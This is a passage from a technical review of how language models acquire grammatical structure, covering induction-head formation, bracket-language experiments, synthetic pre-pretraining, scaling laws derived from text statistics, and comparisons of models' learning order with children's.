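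Other researchers have probed for a full set of probabilities instead of a single symbol. If hidden states generate a text, an observer who knows the rules can calculate how probable each state is after every token, and these probabilities are called a belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on the joint output of two machines that influence each other. A linear reconstruction of the beliefs about both machines emerged over the first few hundred steps, and by step 50,000 it accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in those beliefs.

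A belief state is a stricter target for a probe than the most likely hidden state, because it includes the probability of every state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text controlled by a variable with eight hidden states, and a linear probe could recover an ideal observer's beliefs about the variable. In a control model, the probe recovered these beliefs poorly but still guessed the current state better than chance.

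### From a plateau to a circuit

Few experiments connect a drop in the loss to a specific change inside the network. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) does so for very small transformers trained on a language without tree structure. Each training sequence had 100 tokens, drawn from two or three symbols in most experiments. A new Markov chain generated each sequence, with the next symbol depending only on the current one. Each chain had random probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

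Suppose the sequence so far is *c a b c a b c c a*. A network could ignore the sequence, count how often each symbol has occurred (unigrams), or count what has followed *a* so far (bigrams):

| Strategy | Next is *a* | Next is *b* | Next is *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unigram counts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Bigram counts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

*b* followed both earlier occurrences of *a*. The bigram estimate is 0.6 rather than 1 because the best guess adds one imaginary occurrence of each of the three possible successors, giving (2 + 1)/(2 + 3).

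The loss of a two-layer transformer fell quickly, stayed almost flat for a long time, and then fell quickly again to nearly the lowest possible value. The plateau was at the loss of the unigram strategy. To check that the network was using it, Edelman and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each strategy throughout training. The predictions were closest to the unigram ones during the plateau, then moved away from them and towards the bigram ones at the second drop. Ten networks with different random starts went through the same phases at slightly different times. The experiment assumes unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the plateau.

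The attention weights changed over the same period. At first, they were spread evenly over the sequence. By the end, the two layers formed a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the token just before it, so its activity now includes that token's identity.
2. In the second layer, the last position attends to every position whose preceding token matches the current one. In the example, the final *a* attends to the two *b*s, because both came directly after an *a*.
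3. The network averages the tokens at those positions, which gives the bigram counts.

This is a statistical version of an induction head, a circuit that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Other researchers had found induction heads in language models. One-layer transformers never showed the second drop.

Edelman and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified two-layer model. At the start, the gradient already pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens. But the first layer gets no useful signal to look one token back, because doing so helps only if the second layer can use the result. Its gradient instead pushes it towards the current position, which amounts to counting symbols if the second layer has hardly changed. Once the second layer has begun to match tokens, the first layer's gradient pushes it towards the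 previous position. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in the transformers.

The simplified model also unexpectedly predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would start to attend more to tokens three or five positions back as well as to the previous token, although only the previous token is useful. In a chain with two symbols, the signal from an odd distance has the same sign whether the chain tends to repeat symbols or alternate them, while the signals from even distances have opposite signs in the two kinds of chain and cancel out. The transformers showed this pattern shortly before the second drop, which supports the explanation better than the final attention weights alone.

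The unigram strategy may have slowed the networks' learning. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that all symbols were equally common in the long run, unigram counts became useless, and transformers learned the bigram solution much faster, with no long plateau. Saphra and Lopez found the opposite effect in an LSTM, where familiar short phrases helped it learn a longer dependency. However, Edelman's change also made bigrams more informative, which could account for some of the extra speed. Changing the current symbol changes the probability of a given next symbol by 0.33 on average in the original two-symbol chains and by about 0.5 in the altered ones.

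When each symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went through four phases, predicting uniformly at first, then from unigrams, bigrams and finally trigrams. Those with a single head never got past bigrams.

### Different attention, same answers

The natural circuit to look for in a network trained on a bracket language is one that works like a stack, attending to the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on two kinds of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have stack-like attention.

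The attention patterns also varied greatly between random starts. Wen and colleagues compared 40 networks on the same string by measuring the squared differences between their attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the network received position information, compared with 2.85 for completely random attention patterns.

Their theory explains why so many attention patterns work. A completed pair of brackets has no effect on what can come next, so its two brackets must cancel each other out in the second layer's output. Many attention patterns allow this, including one that gives every earlier token the same weight, and networks with this uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy. Inspecting a single weight matrix can be just as uninformative, because Wen and colleagues proved that two large transformers that compute different things can have an identical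 one.

Cleeremans and colleagues had noticed something similar in 1989. Only their smallest recurrent networks had activity that matched the states of the automaton. Restricting a transformer also made its solutions more alike. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference in attention fell to 0.24.

Properties of the whole computation were more informative. Networks in which completed pairs came closer to cancelling out did better on longer strings. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any change in the network's predictions when completed brackets were added before a string. This improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. Like a swap test, the penalty measures the response to a change in the input that should not matter.

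Attention patterns that resemble a parsing algorithm, such as the boundary patterns of Allen-Zhu and Li, are therefore weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The failure of one-layer networks and the predicted preference for odd distances are better evidence for the induction circuit. Ablation at the saved checkpoints would test the circuit's role directly. If the circuit ended the plateau, making the first layer's attention uniform after the second drop should raise the loss back to at least the unigram level, while the same change during the plateau should have little effect.

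## Transfer experiments: training on a grammar before natural language

If a language model must learn grammatical structure from text, a network that already has some of that structure should need less text. To test this, researchers first train a network on part of a grammar or on a whole synthetic language. They then train it on the full grammar, or on ordinary text, and compare it with a network trained without the first phase.

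### Simple sentences first

Elman's recurrent network failed to learn a grammar with relative clauses when trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when trained on simple sentences first. In 1993 he described how it could also learn from the full mixture if he limited its memory early in training and gradually extended it. This seemed to support a theory that children learn language well because their memory is limited.

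Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained similar networks on similar languages and found that the networks did not need to start with simple sentences or limited memory. Starting small even hindered learning when they made the languages more like English by adding constraints on meaning. The learning curves described earlier suggest a possible reason. Networks trained on a full language often learn to use nearby words before distant ones anyway, so holding back complex sentences may only deprive them of useful data.

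### Part of a grammar first

Schulz and colleagues studied the same question with small transformers. They trained some on a single subgrammar before the full grammar and others on the full grammar throughout, for the same total number of epochs (passes through the data). The first group retained the subgrammar after the switch, whether that part came at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence. Every sentence in the full grammar still contained the part they had already learned, whereas the network mentioned earlier forgot subgrammar A after switching to data without it.

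With two layers, the first group reached a lower final loss despite spending fewer epochs on the full grammar. With four layers, this advantage disappeared, and both groups had lower losses than the two-layer networks.

The first phase also left a mark inside the networks. Schulz and colleagues compared 30 networks with different random starts. The units of two such networks do not correspond one to one, so the researchers used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each network arranges the same tokens. Let K_ij be the dot product of one network's activity at tokens i and j, after subtracting its average activity, and let K′_ij be the same quantity for the other network. Then

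$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. For a grammar resembling the programming language Python, training first on a subgrammar for 20 epochs raised the average CKA between the attention layers of two-layer networks from 0.249 to 0.303 on full-grammar sentences. The average fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511, in the layers that process each position separately. Attention layers also became more alike in four-layer networks, where the loss did not improve, so greater similarity is not a sign of better learning. The increase might also have occurred after training first on an unrelated grammar, which Schulz and colleagues did not test.

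### From brackets to English

Transfer to ordinary text is a harder test, because a bracket language and English have no words in common. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs on piano music, computer code or artificial brackets and tested them on Spanish. Music, code and nested brackets all helped, but a control language whose paired symbols were not nested helped about as much as the nested brackets. In *Injecting Structural Hints* (2023), the same researchers found that brackets that can cross transferred better than brackets that only nest.

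Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried to determine which languages are useful for pre-pretraining, a short first phase on synthetic sequences before ordinary training on text. They compared four:

| Language | Example | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | Nested |
| Many kinds of bracket | ([{}]) | Nested |
| Shuffled brackets | ([{])} | Can cross |
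| Copying | 123123 | All cross |

They proposed that a helpful language should be hierarchical and that transformers should be able to learn it well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. For the second condition they used C-RASP, a restricted programming language based on counting. For every language that a C-RASP program can define, some transformer can recognize it. A program can check shuffled brackets with one counter for each kind, making sure that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. Counters are not enough for nested brackets of several kinds, because the order of the open brackets matters. With two kinds and n open brackets, there are 2ⁿ possible orders, so checking the second half of a string requires n bits of information about the first half. Any language in C-RASP requires only a number of bits proportional to log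 n.

Hu and colleagues trained transformers with 160 million parameters on 10,000 steps of web text, about 665 million tokens, after pre-pretraining of various lengths. They then gave the networks two tests. BLiMP, a test of grammaticality, consists of pairs such as *Only Bill would ever complain* and *Even Bill would ever complain*, and a network scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The retrieval test uses short stories in which someone writes down a list of words, has a coffee and reads the list again. A network that can look up the first list should find the second one easy to predict. The table shows the results at the best length of pre-pretraining for each bracket language and for copying, and after 500 steps for English text and random numbers:

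| First phase | Loss on web text | Grammaticality | Loss on retrieval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| More English text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| One kind of bracket | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| Many kinds of bracket | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| Shuffled brackets | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |

Shuffled brackets did best overall, and 500 steps of training on them lowered the loss more than 500 steps on English did. But the results fit the proposal only loosely. C-RASP cannot define nested brackets of many kinds, yet these did almost as well as shuffled brackets and better than a single kind of bracket, which C-RASP can define.

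The gains in grammaticality are also uncertain. Pre-pretraining on shuffled brackets raised the score by 0.8 points, but scores without pre-pretraining had a spread of 1.1 points either way. The improvement on the retrieval test, from 3.393 to 3.297, was several times larger than the spread on that test.

Hu and colleagues tested pre-pretraining lengths from 500 to 4,000 steps. For each language that helped, the loss on web text fell at first and then rose as pre-pretraining got longer. The best length was 500 steps for shuffled brackets and about 1,000 for nested ones.

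They measured efficiency by the number of text steps that each synthetic step replaced. For example, if 500 steps of brackets followed by 6,000 steps of text reach the same loss as 10,000 steps of text alone, each bracket step has replaced eight text steps. Shuffled brackets replaced about seven in the small model. In a model with 1 billion parameters, training on 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, gave the same loss as training on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone, a saving of 33%.

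To test whether the bracket rule itself mattered, Hu and colleagues made imitations of the shuffled language that kept only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples. All three helped less than the shuffled language itself, though the one based on triples came closest, so local statistics can explain only part of the benefit.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the network reused parts of itself when it moved from brackets to English. After training on brackets, they searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the full network on English and disabled the other half. The remaining heads predicted English better, and scored higher on grammaticality, than the other half alone or randomly chosen halves. This is good evidence that heads formed on brackets stay important. It does not show that those heads handle English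 syntax, because any head that develops early might stay important. Repeating the test with ordinary text in place of brackets in the first phase would show how much of the effect is specific to brackets.

### A first language closer to syntax

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) replaces strings of brackets with sequences modelled on Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a theory of human grammar. The generator builds a clause with three operations. Merge joins two items into a phrase, Agree matches the verb's number to the subject's, and Move copies a phrase to the front and leaves a trace in its old place. The output contains brackets, category labels, number features and traces, but no words.

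Five hundred steps on these sequences reduced the training that a 1-billion-parameter model needed by 29%, the same reduction as with shuffled brackets. Removing any one of the three operations raised the final loss. Of the languages used for pre-pretraining, this one is the most like human syntax, but it did not improve the grammaticality score, which was 75.5%, compared with 75.8% without pre-pretraining and 76.4% after shuffled brackets.

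A simplified version of the generator reached 76.4% and saved 31%, although C-RASP cannot define the language it generates. Mita and colleagues explain its success by "functional landmarks", marker tokens placed next to brackets to show which ones belong together. They argue that without markers, a closing bracket may have several possible partners, which makes the right one harder for the network to find. The evidence that landmarks help is weak, because the saving was only two points larger than with shuffled brackets, and each figure varied by five to seven points between runs.

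Two further experiments give better evidence of a bias towards structure. In the first, Mita and colleagues replaced the content words of English with random ones of the same grammatical type, in both the training and the test text. This hurt networks less after pre-pretraining on the syntactic sequences than after pre-pretraining on shuffled brackets. In the second, they trained networks on English with its order reversed, and those that had started with the syntactic sequences adapted more slowly. The second result may only show that these networks had learned a direction, since the generator always puts a phrase's label before its contents. Shuffled brackets give networks little information about direction, because a string read backwards, with opening and closing brackets exchanged, is still valid.

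### Larger models and longer training

These benefits could have been a temporary head start for small models. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Most runs used 21 billion tokens of text, more than ten times as many as in the earlier experiments, and the longest used 100 billion. The researchers also varied the mix of web pages, code and mathematics in the text.

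They compared five versions of the first training phase, each 500 steps long. The first two used shuffled brackets and Mita and colleagues' simplified generator. The third, Set, used lists of numbers, each followed by the same list without its duplicates. The fourth used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its neighbours. The fifth, a control, used ordinary text from the same source as the main training data.

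Pre-pretraining on shuffled brackets raised the average score on ten general benchmarks, which test reading, science and common sense, by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture. The mean gain in those nine was 1.6 points. Two of the three exceptions used the OLMo3 mixture, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not identify why. OLMo3's larger share of mathematics was not the cause, because raising the share in another mixture from 1.3% to 17% left the gain almost unchanged. Removing web text from that other mixture, however, reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2.

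The gains also persisted with longer training. With 3 billion parameters, a model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while one trained only on text scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket phase used about 1 billion tokens, so it saved at least 20 billion overall. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but the gain at the end of training was 1.0.

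Yamaguchi and colleagues then checked whether better grammar explained these gains. They averaged each score over six checkpoints and called a gain stable if it was larger than its standard deviation across them. The changes below are averages of their published figures over the 12 combinations:

| Measure | Change after brackets | Stable gains after brackets | Change after ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
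| General benchmarks | +1.2 points | 10 of 12 | +0.1 points |
| Grammaticality | +0.7 points | 1 of 12 | +0.6 points |
| Loss on retrieval test | −0.055 | 7 of 12 | −0.015 |

The average change in grammaticality after training on brackets is close to what the two earlier studies found. But the control on ordinary text produced nearly the same change, so the brackets themselves had almost no effect. The measure is also very noisy. In half of the 12 combinations, brackets appeared to help grammaticality at the final checkpoint but harm it on average over checkpoints, or the reverse. In one model, grammaticality rose by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but fell by 0.3 on average. The earlier studies found gains of less than one point at the end of training, which could easily have been due to chance.

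### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of pre-pretraining to a grammatical prior. They propose that the network learns to handle hierarchical structure and then applies this ability to English. The larger experiments are strong evidence against this explanation, because general performance improved without a matching gain in grammaticality. In one of the 12 combinations, grammaticality rose by 4.1 points while the benchmark average fell by 0.5.

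Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that networks instead learn to retrieve information from far back in the text. The benchmarks support this. The most consistent gains came on three tests whose answers depend on an earlier passage, including one that asks for the last word of a story. Three of the four synthetic first phases helped, and those three also improved the retrieval score. The fourth, Set, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points and made retrieval much worse.

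The link between benchmark gains and retrieval is looser than these averages suggest. When the experimenters repeated one combination with three random starts, the benchmark average rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the retrieval score got slightly worse in the second run. In the longest run on web text alone, the benchmark gain at 100 billion tokens was 1.6 points, although both retrieval and grammaticality were worse than without brackets. The largest improvement in retrieval in the main comparison came from the control on ordinary text, in a model whose benchmark average rose by only about 0.3 points.

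The retrieval score is part of the problem because it averages the loss over the whole story instead of only the repeated list. A network that gets better at predicting English in general will improve its score without retrieving anything. Subtracting the loss on the second list from the loss on the first would give a cleaner measure, which researchers could calculate from the published models without further training.

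The synthetic tasks don't separate the two explanations as neatly as their descriptions suggest either. Hu and colleagues published the program that generates their shuffled brackets. After *([{*, it opens another bracket half the time, choosing among all 64 kinds, and otherwise closes one of the three open kinds at random:

| Next symbol | Nested brackets | Shuffled brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Any opening bracket | 1/2 in total | 1/2 in total |
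| } | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| ] | 0 | 1/6 |
| ) | 0 | 1/6 |

To predict shuffled brackets perfectly, a model must track which kinds are open and, near the program's depth limit, the total number of open brackets. It doesn't need to represent a tree or the position of any earlier bracket. A transformer may still learn to search for the matching opening bracket, because attention makes such searches easy.

Set, on the other hand, seems to require more retrieval than Yamaguchi and colleagues allow. They argue that it fails because a network only has to remember which numbers have already appeared, but to turn *5 2 2 7* into *5 2 7*, the network also has to find its place in the original list. Training first on the copying language of Hu and colleagues, an even purer retrieval task, improved the retrieval score from 3.393 to 3.341 but slightly raised the loss on web text, so practice at finding an earlier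 position is evidently not enough to make a first phase useful.

Landmarks, which should make retrieval easier, gave no advantage in the larger models. At a model size of 3 billion parameters, the simplified generator raised the benchmark average by 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for shuffled brackets. It also improved the retrieval score less than shuffled brackets did.

Better retrieval therefore remains the more plausible of the two explanations, but no experiment has shown that it causes the gains. Researchers could test this by finding the attention heads that look up repeated words in the fully trained models, disabling them, and checking whether the advantage of pre-pretraining disappears. They could also train on pairs of symbols that are never nested but have the same distances between partners as nested brackets. If the two languages helped equally, as similar ones did in Papadimitriou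 and Jurafsky's experiments with LSTMs, the benefit would not come from hierarchy.

### Grammars, automata and music

The benefit of training on a grammar first may not be specific to grammars. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on one of several kinds of data, then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Some of the data came from PCFGs with rules taken from an English treebank, which are much closer to real syntax than brackets are. The alternatives included cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences and random numbers.

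Training first on music, the grammars or an automaton with 16 possible states per cell lowered the later loss on text most, and music did as well as the grammars. In the best cases, networks reached the same loss with about 60% of the usual number of tokens, including those from the first phase. Giving the words in the grammars realistic frequencies rather than equal ones made no difference. An automaton with 256 states per cell, whose behaviour is noisier, gave an early advantage that later disappeared.

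Veitsman and colleagues also measured how far the attention weights moved during training on text. The weights moved least in the networks with the lowest losses, and the correlation between movement and loss across first phases was 0.96. The researchers suggest that useful data puts a network in a better starting position. The correlation fits that idea but doesn't explain it, since the weights of a network with less left to learn would move less anyway. Movement during the first phase was a poor predictor of later loss, because the noisy automaton changed the weights a great deal and brought no lasting benefit.

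None of the synthetic or other non-language data clearly improved the networks' scores on linguistic benchmarks, even on tasks chosen to test syntax. Training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any of the other data did, and raised benchmark scores by a little over one point. This seems to conflict with the larger experiments, in which extra text made almost no difference, but the results probably differ because of the amount of text that followed. Veitsman and colleagues used a small corpus meant to resemble a child's experience, only a third of which was English, so the Wikipedia articles added a good deal of new English. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, the first phase on text added only 1 billion tokens to the 21 billion that followed.

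## Evidence from models trained on natural text

Researchers have tested in two ways whether the findings of grammar experiments hold for natural text. Some have used a theory of synthetic languages to predict how fast a model's loss falls with more training text. Others have examined checkpoints of language models to see what the models learn first.

### From the statistics of a text to its learning curve

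Cagnetta and Wyart tested their idea of an effective context window on Shakespeare's plays, where correlations fell as distance to the power −1.4. They found that the loss of networks with short contexts levelled off at training-set sizes that depended on those correlations.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went on to predict how fast the loss falls before it levels off. Their prediction needs two exponents, each measured from the text.

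The exponent γ describes the value of extra context. Write H_n for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit H_∞, the uncertainty that remains however much context a reader has:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The exponent β describes how correlations fade with distance. For each distance n, the researchers made a table of the correlations between all pairs of tokens n positions apart. They took its largest singular value, the strength of its strongest pattern, as the strength of the correlation:

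$$C(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

The derivation then takes three steps:

1. In a training set of P tokens, sampling error in such a table is proportional to 1/√P. A correlation at distance n stands out only if it is larger than this error, so the effective context window n* grows as P^(1/2β).
2. A model that makes good use of its window has a loss close to H at n*.
3. Putting the window from step 1 into the formula for the entropy gives

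$$L - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/2\beta}$$

The researchers measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, for entropy | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, for correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss, γ/2β | 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185 | 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141 |
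| Data needed to double the window | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | about 40 times as much | about 140 times as much |

The last two rows follow from the exponents. Doubling the window requires a much smaller increase in data here than in the main example of the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), where it took 64 times as much. But each doubling removes only about a fifth of the excess loss on TinyStories and a sixth on WikiText.

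### How well the prediction fits

To test the prediction, the researchers trained separate transformers on increasingly large portions of each corpus. On WikiText, the measured exponent matched the prediction within the margins of error when they fitted all eight training-set sizes. On TinyStories, it matched when they fitted up to ten of the first twelve sizes.

They also tested the theory on each context length separately. The usual loss is an average over predictions made with one token of context, two tokens, and so on. According to the theory, the loss curves for different context lengths have the same shape, but the curve for n tokens of context is shifted towards larger training sets by a factor of n^(2β). On TinyStories, for example, predictions from 32 tokens of context should need about 39 times as much data as predictions from 4 tokens to reach the same stage. When the researchers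 rescaled the curves to remove this shift, the curves nearly coincided in both corpora. This is stronger evidence than the match of a single exponent, because dozens of curves have to line up when rescaled with the same two numbers.

The measurement of γ depends more on neural networks than it appears to from the formula. Nobody can find H_n in real text by counting, because almost every long context occurs only once. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated H_n from the losses of their best-trained models, which on average can never be lower than H_n. Several kinds of network, including one that is not a transformer, gave similar values of γ, so the estimate does not depend on one design. An earlier estimate of γ, made by compressing mostly news text, was 0.23.

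The correlations in WikiText fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another beyond it, with a peak near 10, so they do not follow a single power law. The researchers used the first rate and ignored the peak. With LLaMA-style transformers, a newer design, the TinyStories curves lined up better when β was between 0.6 and 0.7 than at the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would predict a loss exponent of 0.25, yet the overall loss of these networks was still compatible with an exponent of 0.185. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

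The test also covers only two corpora, and their predicted exponents differ by just 0.044, while the combined uncertainty of the two predictions is 0.028. A corpus whose correlations fade much faster or slower would be a harder test.

### Fast learning within the window

Step 2 of the derivation assumes that soon after correlations across a stretch of context become detectable, a model learns to use that context well. More precisely, the model's errors inside its window must shrink faster than the loss falls as the window grows. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this in a GPT-2-style transformer trained on TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. With enough data, the remaining error at each context length fell faster than P^(−0.185).

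They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for n-gram models, which need far more data as the number of possible contexts grows. A deep network trained on natural text might improve faster than the formula predicts if it could use correlations with distant hidden symbols. Convolutional networks could do this in the RHM, so they needed less data than transformers.

The largest training sets in these experiments gave effective windows of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, which is enough for a good deal of syntax. But large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and no one has tested the prediction at that scale.

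### Power laws in data that have none

A loss that falls as a power of the amount of data does not by itself show that a model is using more context. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links. Each token names a point, and the next token is one of its neighbours, chosen at random. The frequencies of tokens and of pairs follow no power law, and correlations fall exponentially with distance. Even so, the loss above its minimum possible value fell as roughly the −0.75 power of the amount of data. A power law fitted the curves with a squared error 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential.

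Here the network has to estimate a table of probabilities. Sampling errors in such a table shrink gradually as data accumulate, and simply counting pairs would make the excess loss fall as the power −1 of the amount of data. The task requires only one token of context, so the whole loss comes from errors inside the window, which the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues assumes to be small. The two results are therefore compatible. But they make the separate curves for each context length more important, because a random walk has the same entropy for one token of context as for fifty, and so has no γ and could not produce the same pattern.

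Barkeshli and colleagues then moved from simple data towards natural text. They trained a small transformer on web pages, had it generate new text, and trained other transformers on the result. The simplest version came from a table of word pairs:

| Training text | Estimated entropy per token | Exponent of the loss with data |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from word pairs | 5.40 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 |
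| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | about 0.5 |

The entropy decreases from the top of the table to the bottom because richer text has more structure for a model to use. The exponent hardly changes, even though text generated from word pairs has no syntax beyond neighbouring words. At least in these small models, the exponent is a poor indicator of what kind of structure the network is learning.

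These exponents are also about three times as large as those for TinyStories and WikiText, probably because the studies treat the lowest possible loss differently. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate minimum loss for each model size and subtracted it. Their models had contexts of only 50 or 100 tokens, so this minimum includes loss that a longer context could have removed. Cagnetta and colleagues subtracted nothing when they rescaled their curves, which amounts to treating H_∞ as negligible.

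Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in published results for the Pythia language models. The omission does not necessarily invalidate the test on TinyStories and WikiText, because it affects the measured γ and the measured learning curve in the same way. If the loss depends on the data only through the window, its slope against the amount of data is its slope against context length divided by 2β, whether or not both curves include a constant. However, the values 0.185 and 0.141 then describe only the measured range, because the curves have to flatten as the loss approaches H_∞.

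### Word frequencies, then word pairs

Checkpoints of models trained on text give more direct evidence of what a model uses at each stage of training. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two LSTMs and two transformers on books and Wikipedia articles. One transformer was based on GPT-2 and the other on BERT, which fills in masked tokens using the words on both sides. At about 200 points in training, they compared each model's predictions with overall word frequencies and with the probabilities given by neighbouring words alone.

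The predictions of all four models first moved towards word frequencies, then towards word-pair probabilities, and then away from both. The move towards word frequencies made predictions temporarily worse for some rare words. At the start of training, a model gives every token roughly the same probability. When it begins to predict from frequency, it gives a rare word such as *lollipop* a lower probability than that.

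The small transformers of Edelman and colleagues went through the same stages when they estimated a Markov chain from its output. The first stage would be invisible in the RHM, because its tokens are about equally common and predicting from frequency is hardly better than guessing.

Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, suggest that transformers learn from neighbouring words first because of how they are designed. They trained a minimal transformer on 92 sentences such as *robin can fly*. It first learned which words can follow *can*, and only later took account of *robin*. Information about the current word reaches the output by a direct connection, through two tables of weights. Information about an earlier word has to pass through the attention mechanism and four tables, which must all be adjusted together.

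This could explain the word-pair stage in GPT-2 but not in BERT, where a masked position contains no word of its own and information about neighbouring words has to arrive through attention, just as it does for distant words. A more likely reason in BERT is that neighbouring words are usually the most informative. This explanation agrees with the Markov-chain experiments of Yüksel and colleagues, in which transformers learned the most important group of tokens first even when it was the furthest away.

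*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) compared small GPT-2-style models with simpler predictors on the 67 tests in BLiMP, which use pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, to see which predictors did well and badly on the same tests as the language models. Early in training, the closest matches were two predictors that ignored word order, one using all the preceding words and the other only the last five. Later, n-gram models, which use word order, matched better. A language model may therefore use a distant word as a clue to the topic before it uses the order of nearby words. In most synthetic languages a token has no topic, so experiments on those languages could not have found this stage. The evidence is indirect, though, because two models can do badly on the same tests for different reasons.

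### A stable order, with some false starts

Choshen and colleagues also compared the order in which different models learned to pass the tests. Models with different random starts had almost the same strengths and weaknesses after about 10,000 steps. Two GPT-2-style models of different sizes had a correlation above 0.9 when the researchers compared them at points where both models predicted text equally well. The choice of training text mattered more than the random start, but its influence shrank as training went on.

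In the question-formation experiments, by contrast, the rule a network learned often depended on its random initialization. The data probably explain the difference, because ordinary text contains at least some decisive evidence for many constructions. A stable order of learning on text therefore doesn't show that models would agree when the data lack such evidence.

Good scores early in training can also have little to do with grammar. Choshen and colleagues tested a predictor that uses only word frequencies. It got every sentence pair right in 7 of the 67 tests and 98.1% right in another, but every pair wrong in 8. Early in training, their language model succeeded and failed on some of the same tests.

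On some tests, its accuracy later fell almost to zero. On one of these, a model can get a perfect score simply by preferring *he* or *she* to *himself* or *herself*. A model that begins with this preference passes the test, then fails it when it starts to use context but has not learned the rule for reflexive pronouns. An experimenter who looked only at the early checkpoints would conclude that the model had learned the rule and forgotten it. With a synthetic language, researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the model's predictions with the true probabilities.

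### Comparisons with children

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, asked whether models learn constructions in the same order as children. They trained 48 GPT-2-style models from different random starts on WikiText and gave them 96 tests every 100 training steps. By the end, all the models were above chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74.

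For comparison, they used recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as *what*, and then relative clauses. The researchers matched each stage with a test of subject-verb agreement in the same type of sentence. Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three tests in the children's order.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. Three tests can come in only six orders, so one model has a one-in-six chance of matching the children's order by luck. The 46 models share a design and a training text and learn things in a similar order, so if one matches by luck, most of the others will too. Evanson and colleagues treat the models as independent, which makes a coincidence look almost impossible.

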